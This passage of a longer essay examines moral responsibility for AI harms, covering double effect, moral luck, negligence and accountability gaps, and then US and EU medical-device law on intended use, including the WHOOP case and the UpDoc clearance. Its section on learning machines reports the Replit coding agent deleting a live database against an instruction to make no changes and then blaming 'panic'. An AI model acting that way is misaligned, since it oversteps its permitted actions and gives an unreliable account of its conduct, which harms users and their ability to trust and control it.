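The well-meaning laboratory seems to meet all four conditions. Advising people about medicines is good, the laboratory does not want the deaths, the 100 survive because of sound advice and not because two others die, and the benefit is large compared with the harm. The malicious laboratory fails the second condition. It also uses a bad effect as a means, since it needs the deaths to make its profit.

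Under the doctrine, people can still be blamed for harm that nobody wanted, although it is sometimes read as excusing all such harm. The condition of proportion still applies, and plausible versions also require people to look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer argued that those who foresee harming bystanders must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm. If a warning on the screen would have prevented one of the two deaths, the well-meaning laboratory should have added it, however sincerely it regretted the deaths.

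The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that the doctrine is wrong to make an act's permissibility depend on intention. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, quotes and disputes a passage in which a pilot asks whether he may bomb a military target next to a children's hospital. Thomson says it would be very strange to reply that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the target or at the children, as if he had to look inward to find out. In her view, the answer depends on what the bombs will do and what is at stake in the war. She also imagines a man who, intending to kill his sick wife, buys what he thinks is poison but is actually the only cure for her illness. She thinks he may surely give it to her, although he is gravely at fault for wanting to kill her.

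T. M. Scanlon developed this reply in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He separates whether an act is permissible, which someone asks when deciding what to do, from how well that person decided. The reasons a person acts on give the act its *meaning*, roughly its significance for the person and for others, and blame is a response to that meaning. On this view, if the well-meaning laboratory may release its system, the malicious one may too. But people have good reason to stop trusting the malicious laboratory or working with it, and Scanlon thinks much of blame consists of such responses.

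Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that intention sometimes affects what is permissible even on Scanlon's view. Intention helps to predict what a person will do next, as in Alexander's example of the cancer hospital. The malicious laboratory, for instance, would presumably hide any fix for the overdoses. Intention also matters when others cooperate only because they believe someone has a particular intention. If a hospital shares its patients' records with the malicious laboratory because it thinks the laboratory wants to help the patients, the hospital has been deceived, which is wrong in itself.

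Lillehammer doubts that this covers every case. Suppose someone reveals an embarrassing truth about a friend purely to humiliate him, when the truth would have come out anyway. The intention seems to be part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and so part of what makes it wrong. McMahan defends the relevance of intention more broadly. He grants that people seldom decide what is permissible by examining their own intentions, but argues that we can still tell a pilot who already plans to kill children to spread terror that he may not drop the bombs for that reason.

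McMahan also answers the complaint that the children are no worse off for being killed intentionally. In his example, a bystander can save a man from a murderer only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of the bystander's bones. The bystander may decline to fire, but he may not shoot the man to preserve his organs for transplant, even though the man would die at about the same time either way. Most non-consequentialist critics of the doctrine accept this difference between killing and letting die, so they already accept that a fact about the agent can make an act wrong even when it doesn't change the victim's fate.

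That is a good reply to one argument against the doctrine, but it doesn't show that the doctrine is true, and McMahan thought it had probably become a minority view among moral philosophers. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, agrees with critics that Scanlon attacked an absolutist form of the doctrine, on which aiming at an innocent person's death is always wrong, but argues that Scanlon's distinction between permissibility, meaning and blame would survive even if that attack failed. In the case of the two laboratories, both sides can agree that the system is equally dangerous in the two towns and that the malicious staff are to blame. They disagree only about whether its release was wrong.

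They would also need to know that the intention was there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. This is awkward for the doctrine, which needs a neutral way to tell intended harms from side effects. It is also a reason to be wary of inferring makers' motives from a system's harms, since people who hate what a product does may attribute malice to its makers for that reason alone.

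### Equal care, unequal luck

Suppose that two other laboratories each release a medicines adviser after equally careful testing. On the available evidence, each system will save five lives in its first year and has a 2 percent chance of causing one death. Both save five people, but one also gives a patient advice that kills her.

The *expected consequences* of an act are its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Counting only lives, they are the same for both releases:

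5 − (0.02 × 1) = 4.98 lives saved

The lucky laboratory saved five lives and the unlucky one saved a net four. The lucky laboratory did better if acts are judged by their *actual consequences*, but the two did equally well if acts are judged by their expected consequences. Only expected consequences could have guided either laboratory, since neither knew which of them would be unlucky.

Philosophers discuss this difference as *moral luck*, which arises when people rightly judge someone for something that depended partly on factors beyond that person's control. It conflicts with the appealing principle that people deserve moral judgment only for what they control. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) gives the example of a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he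 can reproach himself only for a slight lapse, although he was just as negligent.

Nagel observes that in cases of negligence or failed attempts, people's overall judgments seem to follow a product:

culpability = fault × seriousness of the outcome

He offers this as a description of how people judge, and he finds it hard to justify. But it shows why it matters whether the two laboratories were careful enough, and not just equally careful. If neither was at fault, the formula assigns no blame to either, however terrible the death. If both skipped the same simple check, it assigns more blame to the unlucky one. Nagel's driver who is without fault will still feel terrible, but he has nothing to reproach himself for. Bernard Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*, which differs from a bystander's regret and may include a wish to make amends.

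Michael Zimmerman's distinction between the *scope* of responsibility and its *degree*, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, avoids much of the puzzle. If two laboratories are equally negligent but only one's system kills someone, that laboratory is responsible for more things, including a death, but is not more blameworthy. This seems right for judging people, though the grieving family still has a claim against that laboratory that nobody has against the other.

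Bad outcomes are also evidence of carelessness. Suppose that one laboratory in ten is careless, that a careless laboratory's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a death in its first year, and that a careful one's has a 2 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, a death raises the probability that a laboratory was careless from 10 percent to about 53 percent, while a year without a death lowers it only to about 8 percent. A death is therefore a good reason to investigate, but if the investigation finds that the laboratory was as careful as a luckier one whose system caused no death, the death is no further evidence of fault.

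People tend to infer negligence from a bad outcome instead of investigating whether there was any. In experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, participants who compared two stories differing only in outcome mostly judged the people in them equally blameworthy. Participants who read only one story blamed the person more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they thought that person had been more negligent. Real inquiries into AI accidents are more like reading one story, since they examine a single case whose outcome is already known. A panel could guard against this bias by judging the testing records of several comparable laboratories before learning which one was involved in a death.

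### Negligence and the reward for not looking

Expected consequences depend on whose expectations count. A laboratory that has never tested its system may sincerely believe that the system cannot kill anyone. Judging the laboratory by its own beliefs would mean excusing it for its ignorance, while judging it by everything that later turned out to be true would mean blaming careful people for bad luck. Negligence is a standard between these two, based on what a reasonable person in the laboratory's position would have foreseen.

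According to Wołk, Scanlon holds that negligence is impermissible because the agent should have foreseen the harm, whereas a true accident is not, since the agent could neither foresee nor control it. This distinction does not depend on intention. Wołk gives the example of a man who drinks a third glass of wine to enjoy his friends' company and crashes his car on the way home. He neither intended nor foresaw the crash, but he had every opportunity to foresee it.

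Ignorance is *culpable* when a person is to blame for not knowing. In 1983 the American philosopher Holly Smith analysed such cases as a pair of acts. The person first fails to find something out, then later does harm because he doesn't know it. The philosopher Gideon Rosen has raised the sceptical objection that if the later act is blameworthy only because the earlier one was, and the earlier one was also done in ignorance, the blame must be traced further back, to an act the person knew was wrong. Such acts may be rare and hard to identify. The usual reply is that failing to care enough to check is already a fault, even in someone who never thinks about checking. This reply is persuasive in the case of designers of medical products, because checking is part of the job they took on.

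Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, gives three causes of unintended harm from technology. Developers may not have taken due care to anticipate the harm, they may have been unable to know about it, or the outcome may still have been undetermined because it depended on later events and other people's choices. Only the lack of care clearly justifies blame, and van de Poel admits that it can be hard to tell afterwards which cause applied. He argues that AI systems that act and adapt without human intervention are especially prone to harm from the other two causes.

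Designers may still be responsible for harm they didn't intend. Even if they can't foresee which harm a system will do, they may be able to foresee that it will do something unexpected. Van de Poel says they should monitor how the system changes and keep earlier versions so they can restore one. A laboratory that releases an adaptive system that advises on medicines, with no way to reverse its changes, is at fault even if nobody could have predicted the particular bad advice.

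The standard works best where finding out was easy. Computing Cases' *Therac-25*, a teaching resource on the radiation machine, points out that unreported accidents, at the least, do nothing to prevent later ones. It also notes that when the television camera in the treatment room was unplugged, the operator could not see that a patient was in trouble. Plugging in a camera takes almost no effort, and nobody needed to understand the faulty software to know that the patient should be watched. The lapse was the clinic's, so it doesn't excuse the manufacturer, but it shows that deployers can be culpably ignorant too.

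The hospital's chatbot is a similar case. Suppose that reading a sample of its night-time conversations would cost the company $3,000, that there is a 10 percent chance of finding a dangerous pattern, and that correcting the pattern would prevent $500,000 of harm. The expected benefit of looking is $50,000, so the company should look. But if others judge it only by the harms it knows about, the company is better off not looking. It saves $3,000, keeps a clean record, and avoids a 10 percent chance of finding a problem that it must then fix, disclose and perhaps pay for.

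Judging by *known* effects therefore rewards companies for not looking, especially those with the most reason to suspect a problem. Judging by effects that a reasonable search would have revealed removes that reward, because the company is then responsible for the pattern whether or not it reads the conversations. This significantly changes the idea of judging by effects, because it requires a view about what designers should have investigated, which depends on what the system was for, who was likely to use it and what similar products had already done. Rules that require companies to report accidents also help, though they do little about harms that nobody has noticed. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, American regulators restructured their reporting rules for radiation equipment after the Therac-25 accidents.

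### Why nobody answers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, so that nobody would answer for more and more of the harm that occurred. She relied on Joel Feinberg's analysis, in which a person is to blame for a harm if he caused it and was at fault in causing it. She identified four barriers to accountability, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) updated for machine learning.

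Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability *many hands*. For an AI system that gives advice about medicines, one group chooses the data, another trains the model, another picks the best version and another monitors it in use. They often start from a general-purpose model that a different company built. A biased dataset may do little harm until someone else's choice magnifies the bias. The company that built the original model may share the blame for a bad use of it if the company never made clear what the model was suitable for. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address.

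Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable. When better tools make an error preventable, failing to prevent it can become negligent. But machine learning has also made the excuse more plausible, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94 percent accurate in testing. Its developers can call any single mistake expected. If accuracy later falls, they can call that a bug, even though they may have caused it by testing the system on the wrong patients. People can be blamed even for the expected mistakes, because somebody decided that 94 percent accuracy was good enough to use the system on patients.

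People also use *the computer as a scapegoat*. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, when the bullet helped cause the harm but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues similarly object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it directs attention to the software and away from the people who owe others an explanation. The last barrier is *ownership without liability*. Software companies keep the rights and profits of owners but disclaim responsibility for losses in their terms of service.

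These barriers obstruct different things. *Answering* for a harm means explaining it to people entitled to ask, such as victims, journalists or regulators, and facing their judgment. *Paying* for it means compensating the victims, and under strict liability a company may have to do this even if it was not at fault. *Deserving blame* depends on fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so neglect answerability, which was Nissenbaum's main concern. Cooper and colleagues hold that anyone to blame for a harm should almost always have to answer for it, but others may have to answer too, because they run the organisation, can explain what happened or have the money to put it right.

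The careful but unlucky laboratory should therefore explain the death to the patient's family, and it may be fair to make the laboratory pay compensation, but it does not deserve blame. A careless laboratory deserves blame even if its system happens to hurt nobody, though it then has no victim to compensate.

### Learning machines and the people beside them

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines had created a *responsibility gap*. The makers and operators of such a machine cannot predict what it will do once it has learned from experience, so they lack the control that would make it fair to hold them responsible. The machine cannot be responsible either, because it is not a moral agent. Nobody will therefore be responsible for some harms, and Matthias thought society must either accept this or stop using the machines.

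His argument is strongest for blame and much weaker for answering for harm or paying compensation, since neither requires that anyone predicted the harm. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the supposed gap is several gaps, including ones in culpability, moral accountability and public accountability, with different causes and remedies. Daniel Tigard denied the same year that technology creates any gap, arguing that people's ordinary ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with it. The original argument also proves less about blame than it seems to. A company that releases a machine knowing that it cannot predict what the machine will do has made a choice, and others can judge that choice by the risks the company took. A small class of harms will still follow from reasonable risks, reasonably taken, and for those it seems right that nobody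 is blamed, as with the faultless driver.

People often blame whoever was most directly involved in an accident. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the position of a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the crumple zone of a car takes the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots mishandled the plane. Public attention focused on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. Elish argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to the control they had.

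According to an article on AIhub, operators also do continuous, unseen work to correct a system's mistakes before they cause harm, and others then credit the AI with the resulting reliability. If so, a study of effects can make the system look safer than it is. Suppose that nurses catch nine out of ten dangerous errors by an AI system that advises on medicines. The hospital's records will show one-tenth of the harm that the system would do without the nurses, and a manager who judges the system by those records may decide that the hospital needs fewer nurses.

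When an AI system acts on its own, any harm it causes is further removed from its designer's choices. In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent later attributed the deletion to panic. Accepting that explanation would make the computer a scapegoat, as Nissenbaum describes, except that here the computer also supplied the excuse. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not use that excuse. He apologised, called the deletion unacceptable, and promised a refund and an inquiry into what had gone wrong, so the company both answered for the harm and offered to pay.

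Whether Replit also deserved blame depends on what it should have foreseen. Nobody could have predicted which command the agent would run that day, but the agent could delete live data, and the only safeguard was a written instruction. In response, Replit began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, a precaution software teams had long taken against mistakes by human programmers.

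## Intended use in medical device law

Blame depends partly on what people wanted and foresaw. In medical device law, intention matters earlier, when deciding whether the law applies to a product, often before anyone has used it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a paper for its advisory committee on digital health, quotes the statutory definition. With small exceptions, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions by means that are not mainly chemical. Congress has excluded some software, including functions that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease.

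The same software can therefore be regulated as a medical device or not, depending on how it is sold. A phone app that counts a sleeper's breaths through the microphone is probably not a device if a company sells it to adults who are curious about their sleep, but it is one if the company sells it to parents as a way to catch breathing trouble in a sick infant. The company must then usually satisfy the FDA before selling the app, follow quality rules in making it, and report injuries afterwards. The app makes the same miscounts in both cases, but they matter far more when parents are relying on it to monitor a sick infant.

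A test based on intention has practical advantages. The FDA can apply it before a product is sold, when there are no effects to study, and it keeps the agency from having to regulate most everyday things. Staircases, kitchen scales and search engines all affect people's health, so a law that covered everything with such effects would cover them too. Congress can still dispense with intention. A badly fitted contact lens can damage an eye whatever the reason for wearing it, and in 2005 Congress declared all contact lenses to be devices, including coloured ones that people wear only for their looks.

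### Objective intent

The governing rule is section 801.4 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 801.4). eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines a product's intended uses as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling, or of their representatives. This is intent inferred from outward evidence, so nobody has to find out what an engineer privately hoped, and a company's denial doesn't settle what the intended use is.

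The evidence can come from what those people have said about the product, from its design or composition, and from the circumstances in which they distribute it. Their statements, which are the easiest evidence to find, include labels, advertising, and oral or written remarks, so what a sales representative tells a customer can count as evidence.

When the FDA published the current rule in the Federal Register (2021), it explained how it uses design and circumstances as evidence of intended use. For design, it gave the example of a stent, a small tube that holds a vessel open, which a firm sells for one use but sizes for another. For circumstances, it cited a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves. The manufacturer denied that it meant the gloves for medical procedures, but its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use, and they came with a kind of cornstarch that manufacturers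 use only with medical gloves. The court held that the gloves were devices.

The rule also allows an inference of intent when a firm knows that people use its product for a purpose that appears in neither its labelling nor its advertising. On its own, this would alarm the makers of authorised devices, because doctors may lawfully use a device for something its authorisation doesn't cover, a practice called *off-label use*. On a strict reading, a firm might be held to have a new and unlawful intention just because it read in a medical journal that surgeons were using its product in a new way.

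Under a proviso in the 2021 rule, the FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use based solely on the firm's knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use the device that way. The proviso applies only to devices that the FDA has authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and it covers use by health care providers, not by the public. The firm's knowledge can still count alongside other evidence, such as a course that trains sales staff to promote the new use.

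Within those limits, the proviso gives manufacturers less reason to avoid learning how their devices are used. A maker of heart monitors can survey surgeons about off-label use, and the survey alone would not be enough to establish that the company intends that use. The FDA also said it would not treat a firm's extra safety warnings to doctors about an unapproved use as evidence that the firm intends that use.

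Intended use can also change as a product passes from one firm to another. A distributor or seller who intends a different use than the maker did must supply labelling for it. If a reseller offered the opening-hours chatbot to clinics as a guide to whether patients need emergency care, the reseller's intention could make the chatbot a device, even though the company that built it had warned against medical use.

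### The objection that this evidence is too broad

Industry has long complained that the FDA considers too many kinds of evidence of intended use. One commenter on the draft of the 2021 rule argued that only promotional claims made in the marketplace should count. Others said that relying on a product's design as evidence would discourage firms from developing products with several possible uses, or that using a firm's truthful statements against it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The complaint has some force, because a firm controls its advertising but not what its customers do, and if any relevant fact can prove intent, the firm may not know in advance whether the law covers its product.

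The FDA replied that Congress wrote "intended" in the statute, not "claimed". It took this point from four dissenting justices in a 2000 Supreme Court case about tobacco, in which the majority left the question open. The agency's practical argument is stronger. If only claims counted, sellers could escape the law by saying nothing or lying. The FDA had many examples, mostly involving drugs, for which it uses the same test. Shopkeepers sold synthetic marijuana as incense with a label warning against human consumption. Others sold balloons of laughing gas in a rock concert parking lot, where buyers needed no label, and the court thought the missing label might even strengthen the evidence of intent. One man imported the active ingredient of a cough suppressant and sold it for recreational use, and five of his customers died in the four months his company operated.

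One commenter suggested that the government collect reports of harm from such products, and perhaps describe the risks in labelling, before acting against them. The FDA refused, saying that Congress had required review before sale partly because remedies applied only after sale do not prevent people from being hurt.

These cases justify looking beyond claims, but they are easy ones, since laughing gas at a concert, for example, has only one realistic use. A language model's design suits thousands of uses, so it is weak evidence that the maker intends any particular one, unless developers have tuned the model for medicine or connected it to patients' records. The FDA accepts that claims may matter more where a product has no physiological effect of its own. Its example was honey, which legally became a drug when a seller promoted it as a cure for various diseases. Examining an untuned language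 model, like examining honey, reveals little about what its maker wants people to do with it.

### The WHOOP case

WHOOP, a Boston company, sells a wearable band that tracks exercise, sleep and recovery. Its Blood Pressure Insights feature estimated wearers' blood pressure. The company presented the feature as a wellness tool, but the FDA judged its intended use almost entirely by its function.

On July 14, 2025, the FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter about its blood pressure feature. The agency held that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so the feature met the definition of a device despite WHOOP's wellness claims. It also did not accept that the feature was low-risk, because a wrong reading could have serious consequences for the wearer. WHOOP publicly disagreed, arguing that blood pressure was no more sensitive a measurement than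 heart rate, which wearables already report.

The FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products on January 6, 2026. Under it, the agency does not examine low-risk wellness products to decide whether they are devices, or whether those that are devices comply with the main requirements. The revision extended the policy to some wearables that estimate blood pressure without piercing the skin. Their makers must intend the readings only for wellness, and must not offer them for diagnosis, for managing a disease or as a substitute for an authorised monitor.

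The FDA closed the case in June 2026. In its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), the agency cited the company's changes to the product and its labelling, and the updated guidance. It wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the modified feature, and that the letter covered no other version or product.

The outcome may have changed because of the measurement, the claims or the policy. The letter does not list the modifications, so some may have altered how the band calculates or displays its estimates. But under the FDA's 2025 reasoning, any estimate of blood pressure was diagnostic, so WHOOP could not have resolved that objection by changing the wording while keeping the estimate. The policy therefore had to change for the modified feature to stay on sale without authorisation. The policy change is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the FDA also relied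 on WHOOP's modifications and limited its decision to the modified version.

The FDA decided not to enforce the law against the feature, but it did not conclude that the feature had stopped being a device. The agency could revise its guidance again even if neither the statute nor the band changed.

The danger to wearers depends on what they do with the reading. Suppose that 10,000 people wear such a band, that 2,000 of them have high blood pressure, and that the band gives 500 of those 2,000 a normal reading. If one in ten of the 500 skips a check-up because of it, 50 people miss a diagnosis. If clearer wording about wellness on the label halves that proportion, the number falls to 25. A label can make a product safer, but only by changing what people do, and reading the label doesn't show whether it has.

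### Chatbots that disclaim diagnosis

General-purpose chatbots raise the same question on a much larger scale. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Users can connect their medical records to the feature, which OpenAI said was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

The evidence that 21 CFR 801.4 allows is mixed for such a product but clearer for the hospital's chatbot.

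| Evidence of intent | Opening-hours chatbot | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | The company advertises opening hours and warns against medical use | Terms disclaim diagnosis, while marketing may invite health questions |
| Design | A table of hours and filters on answers | Answers about symptoms and medicines, perhaps with access to records |
| Circumstances | The hospital puts it on the emergency page | The public can use it at any hour, usually with no clinician present |
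| Knowledge of actual use | None until somebody reads the night-time conversations | The company can count the health questions |

A disclaimer is one piece of this evidence and cannot outweigh all the rest. Juries have convicted sellers whose labels read "for research only". But a disclaimer has some value when a product really has many uses, and if the company also trained its model not to diagnose, that design would be evidence in its favor. Much health information isn't diagnosis. A chatbot that explains what cholesterol is does the job of an encyclopedia. One that reads a woman's test results and tells her that she has diabetes and should start a particular drug does what the statute describes, whatever its terms of service. The same chatbot may do both within a minute, which makes it hard to sort its functions into devices and other software.

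The 2021 proviso gives the chatbot company little protection, since it covers authorised devices used by professionals, and a general-purpose chatbot is typically an unauthorised product used by the public. If the company studies its users' medical questions, it may be collecting evidence of its own intent. It therefore has a reason to avoid studying how its product is used. The proviso removes that reason for the maker of heart monitors, although the chatbot's users have a greater need for such study.

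The company also cannot rely on the exclusion for clinical decision support. Congress excluded from the definition of a device some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion on the same day as its wellness guidance. Among other changes, it said that it would not enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. But the exclusion still depends on an expert reader, and the man with chest pain lacked the training to check medical advice.

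### The FDA's papers on generative AI

The FDA's digital health advisory committee first discussed these products in November 2024. In a paper for that meeting, the FDA acknowledged open questions about how to regulate generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, in products that may fall within its jurisdiction. In its paper for a second meeting, held in November 2025 on mental health, the agency reported that it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health uses. Tens of thousands of mental health apps were already available, mostly as wellness products that the agency had not reviewed. The agency recognised that users may not know the difference between these products and medical devices. If so, the legal boundary does little to help them decide which apps to trust.

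On August 18, 2026, the FDA announced a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not guidance, and the agency did not address whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the risks that the FDA identified include unclear intended-use boundaries, false outputs, and performance that worsens between testing and use. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper leaves open which functions are devices at all.

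For functions that are devices, the FDA proposed to assess risk on two axes: what the software does, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels on the first axis: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) illustrates this axis by contrasting a score for someone's future risk of heart disease with an instruction to seek emergency care.

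The hospital's chatbot is an example of a gap in this scheme. When it told the man with chest pain that the clinic opened at eight, it did not direct him to do anything, which would put it at the lowest level of activity. He was harmed because he relied on a correct output for a purpose nobody had planned, and an assessor who considers only the consequences of incorrect outputs would miss this risk.

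In the discussion paper, the FDA took the view that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive if it otherwise directs an action. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, agreed in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asked for positive criteria and worked examples so that different reviewers would classify similar products alike. It also wanted the FDA to count both the harm from sending people to hospital unnecessarily and the harm from failing to send those who need to go.

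The FDA is considering an approach to testing devices before sale that is loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society article *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Lenz describes two parts. Benchmarking would measure clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour on fixed tests. Clinical confirmation would then use real patient data, actors playing patients, or trials in which the software runs without affecting care. The manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device as a whole AI system and could not rely on an evaluation of the underlying model alone.

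The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This is in slight tension with what it argued in 2021, that action after sale comes too late for the people already hurt. But the FDA was objecting then to relying only on later remedies, so the two positions are compatible if monitoring supplements a real review. Lenz reports that the FDA's guidance has offered a similar exchange for other devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice.

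The FDA's comment period closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments, which offered competing advice. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing hospitals and doctors wanted technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The Chamber of Commerce argued for testing specific tasks under defined conditions of use rather than a general "competency". When Reuter (2026) surveyed the responses on November 3 in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, the FDA still only planned to develop a policy.

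### The first clearance

When the FDA was consulting, it had already cleared a product that its maker calls the first of its kind. The FDA's public database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), records that the agency cleared UpDoc as a drug dose calculator on December 23, 2025. In a *510(k)* application, a firm shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, which normally requires the two devices to have the same intended use. UpDoc is software for managing the medication of adults with type 2 diabetes, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*.

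In June 2026 the company announced that its cleared software used large language models to talk to patients. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, checked this against the public record. The FDA's documents mention a conversation service called UpDoc Agent but do not identify any underlying language model. A clinician sets the dosing instructions, glucose targets and safety rules, and the software computes the insulin dose from them. Innolitics infers that a language model conducts the conversation and that fixed logic decides the dose. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the same arrangement.

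Not everyone counts this as a first. After the discussion paper appeared, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The disagreement may be about whether a device counts as a generative AI device when its generative part only handles conversation. That part can still cause harm. If a patient reports a glucose reading of 115 and the language model records 215, the fixed logic will calculate an insulin dose for the wrong number.

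The clearance depends on the intended use staying narrow. The company compared UpDoc with an older system that also recommends the next insulin dose, and Innolitics notes that the application relied only on non-clinical tests. In its clearance letter, the FDA told the company that a major change in intended use would require a new notification. The FDA also approved a plan that lets the company make specified changes without applying again, as long as they leave the fixed dosing logic intact.

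### Intended purpose in European law

European law also starts from purpose, but gives more weight to the manufacturer's words. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines *intended purpose* as the use for which the manufacturer intends a device according to its label, instructions, promotional material, sales statements and clinical evaluation. The EU AI Act has a similar definition. The Medical Device Regulation's definition includes neither the device's design nor the manufacturer's knowledge of what customers actually do with it.

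The Court of Justice of the EU had already taken this position in 2012, under the earlier directive, in *Brain Products*. BioSemi sold a system that records electrical activity in the brain and stated that the system was not for medical use. Brain Products, a competitor, argued that it was a medical device because it investigated a physiological process. The Court held that a product that does this is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. It gave the example of sports equipment that measures how certain organs work without any medical use, and saw no justification for requiring manufacturers to get such equipment certified. On that reasoning, measuring blood pressure would not by itself make a wristband a medical device, which is close to what WHOOP had argued in America.

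In *Snitem* (2017), the Court gave more weight to function. A French trade association and Philips had challenged a national certification rule for software that helps doctors prescribe. The Court held that a software function is a medical device if it uses a particular patient's data to detect problems such as contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if the software never acts on the body. Software that only stores or transmits data is not a medical device, and if a program has both kinds of module, only the medical ones need the certification mark. The two rulings are consistent, since software that checks a patient's prescription against her allergies has an evident medical purpose.

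The Regulation also bars manufacturers from misleading users by suggesting uses outside the stated purpose, so a company cannot safely disclaim diagnosis in its terms and then show a diagnosis in its advertisements. The EU has extended the rules to certain listed products with no medical purpose, such as fillers injected to smooth the skin. As with American contact lenses, EU legislators decided that the physical risk mattered more than the reason for use.

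### What labelling achieves and what it lets makers avoid

From a stated use such as "manages insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes", testers can work out which patients to recruit, which errors to count and which existing treatment to compare against. "Helps with health" is too vague to settle any of these, so a reviewer couldn't pass or fail a product against it. A doctor can also see from the label that the maker hasn't shown the product to work for a child's dose. And because a major change of use requires a new application, the maker can't obtain clearance for an easy task and then freely promote the product for a hard one.

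The same label can keep awkward questions out of the review. A company that expects patients to use its chatbot for diagnosis may avoid years of testing by disclaiming diagnosis, though those patients face the same errors and probably never read the terms. The Chamber of Commerce, a business group, warned that sharp boundaries in the FDA's proposed grid might lead manufacturers to design around the categories instead of reducing the risk. In the United States, 21 CFR 801.4 limits such evasion by admitting evidence of intended use beyond the label, but only when the FDA decides to bring a case. In its wellness guidance, the agency has said it will leave whole classes of low-risk products alone.

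Even when a device is honestly labeled, a finding of substantial equivalence for its intended use does not establish that patients end up better off. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI-enabled device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, the search found that only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, 12 had peer-reviewed publications, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed some studies, and its results are not evidence that the other devices do harm.

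The weakness is in treating the label as the limit of what a maker must investigate. If a maker learns that a third of its users want to use its product for something the label excludes, it could test that use, block it, or redesign the product so that mistakes in that use do little damage. Any of these would serve those users better than a longer disclaimer.

### Recalls and reports of harm

Once a device is on sale, American law requires firms to collect some evidence of its effects. A manufacturer must generally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have reporting duties too. The rules expressly cover harm from user error or inadequate labelling, so a manufacturer cannot ignore a death just because somebody did not use the device as intended.

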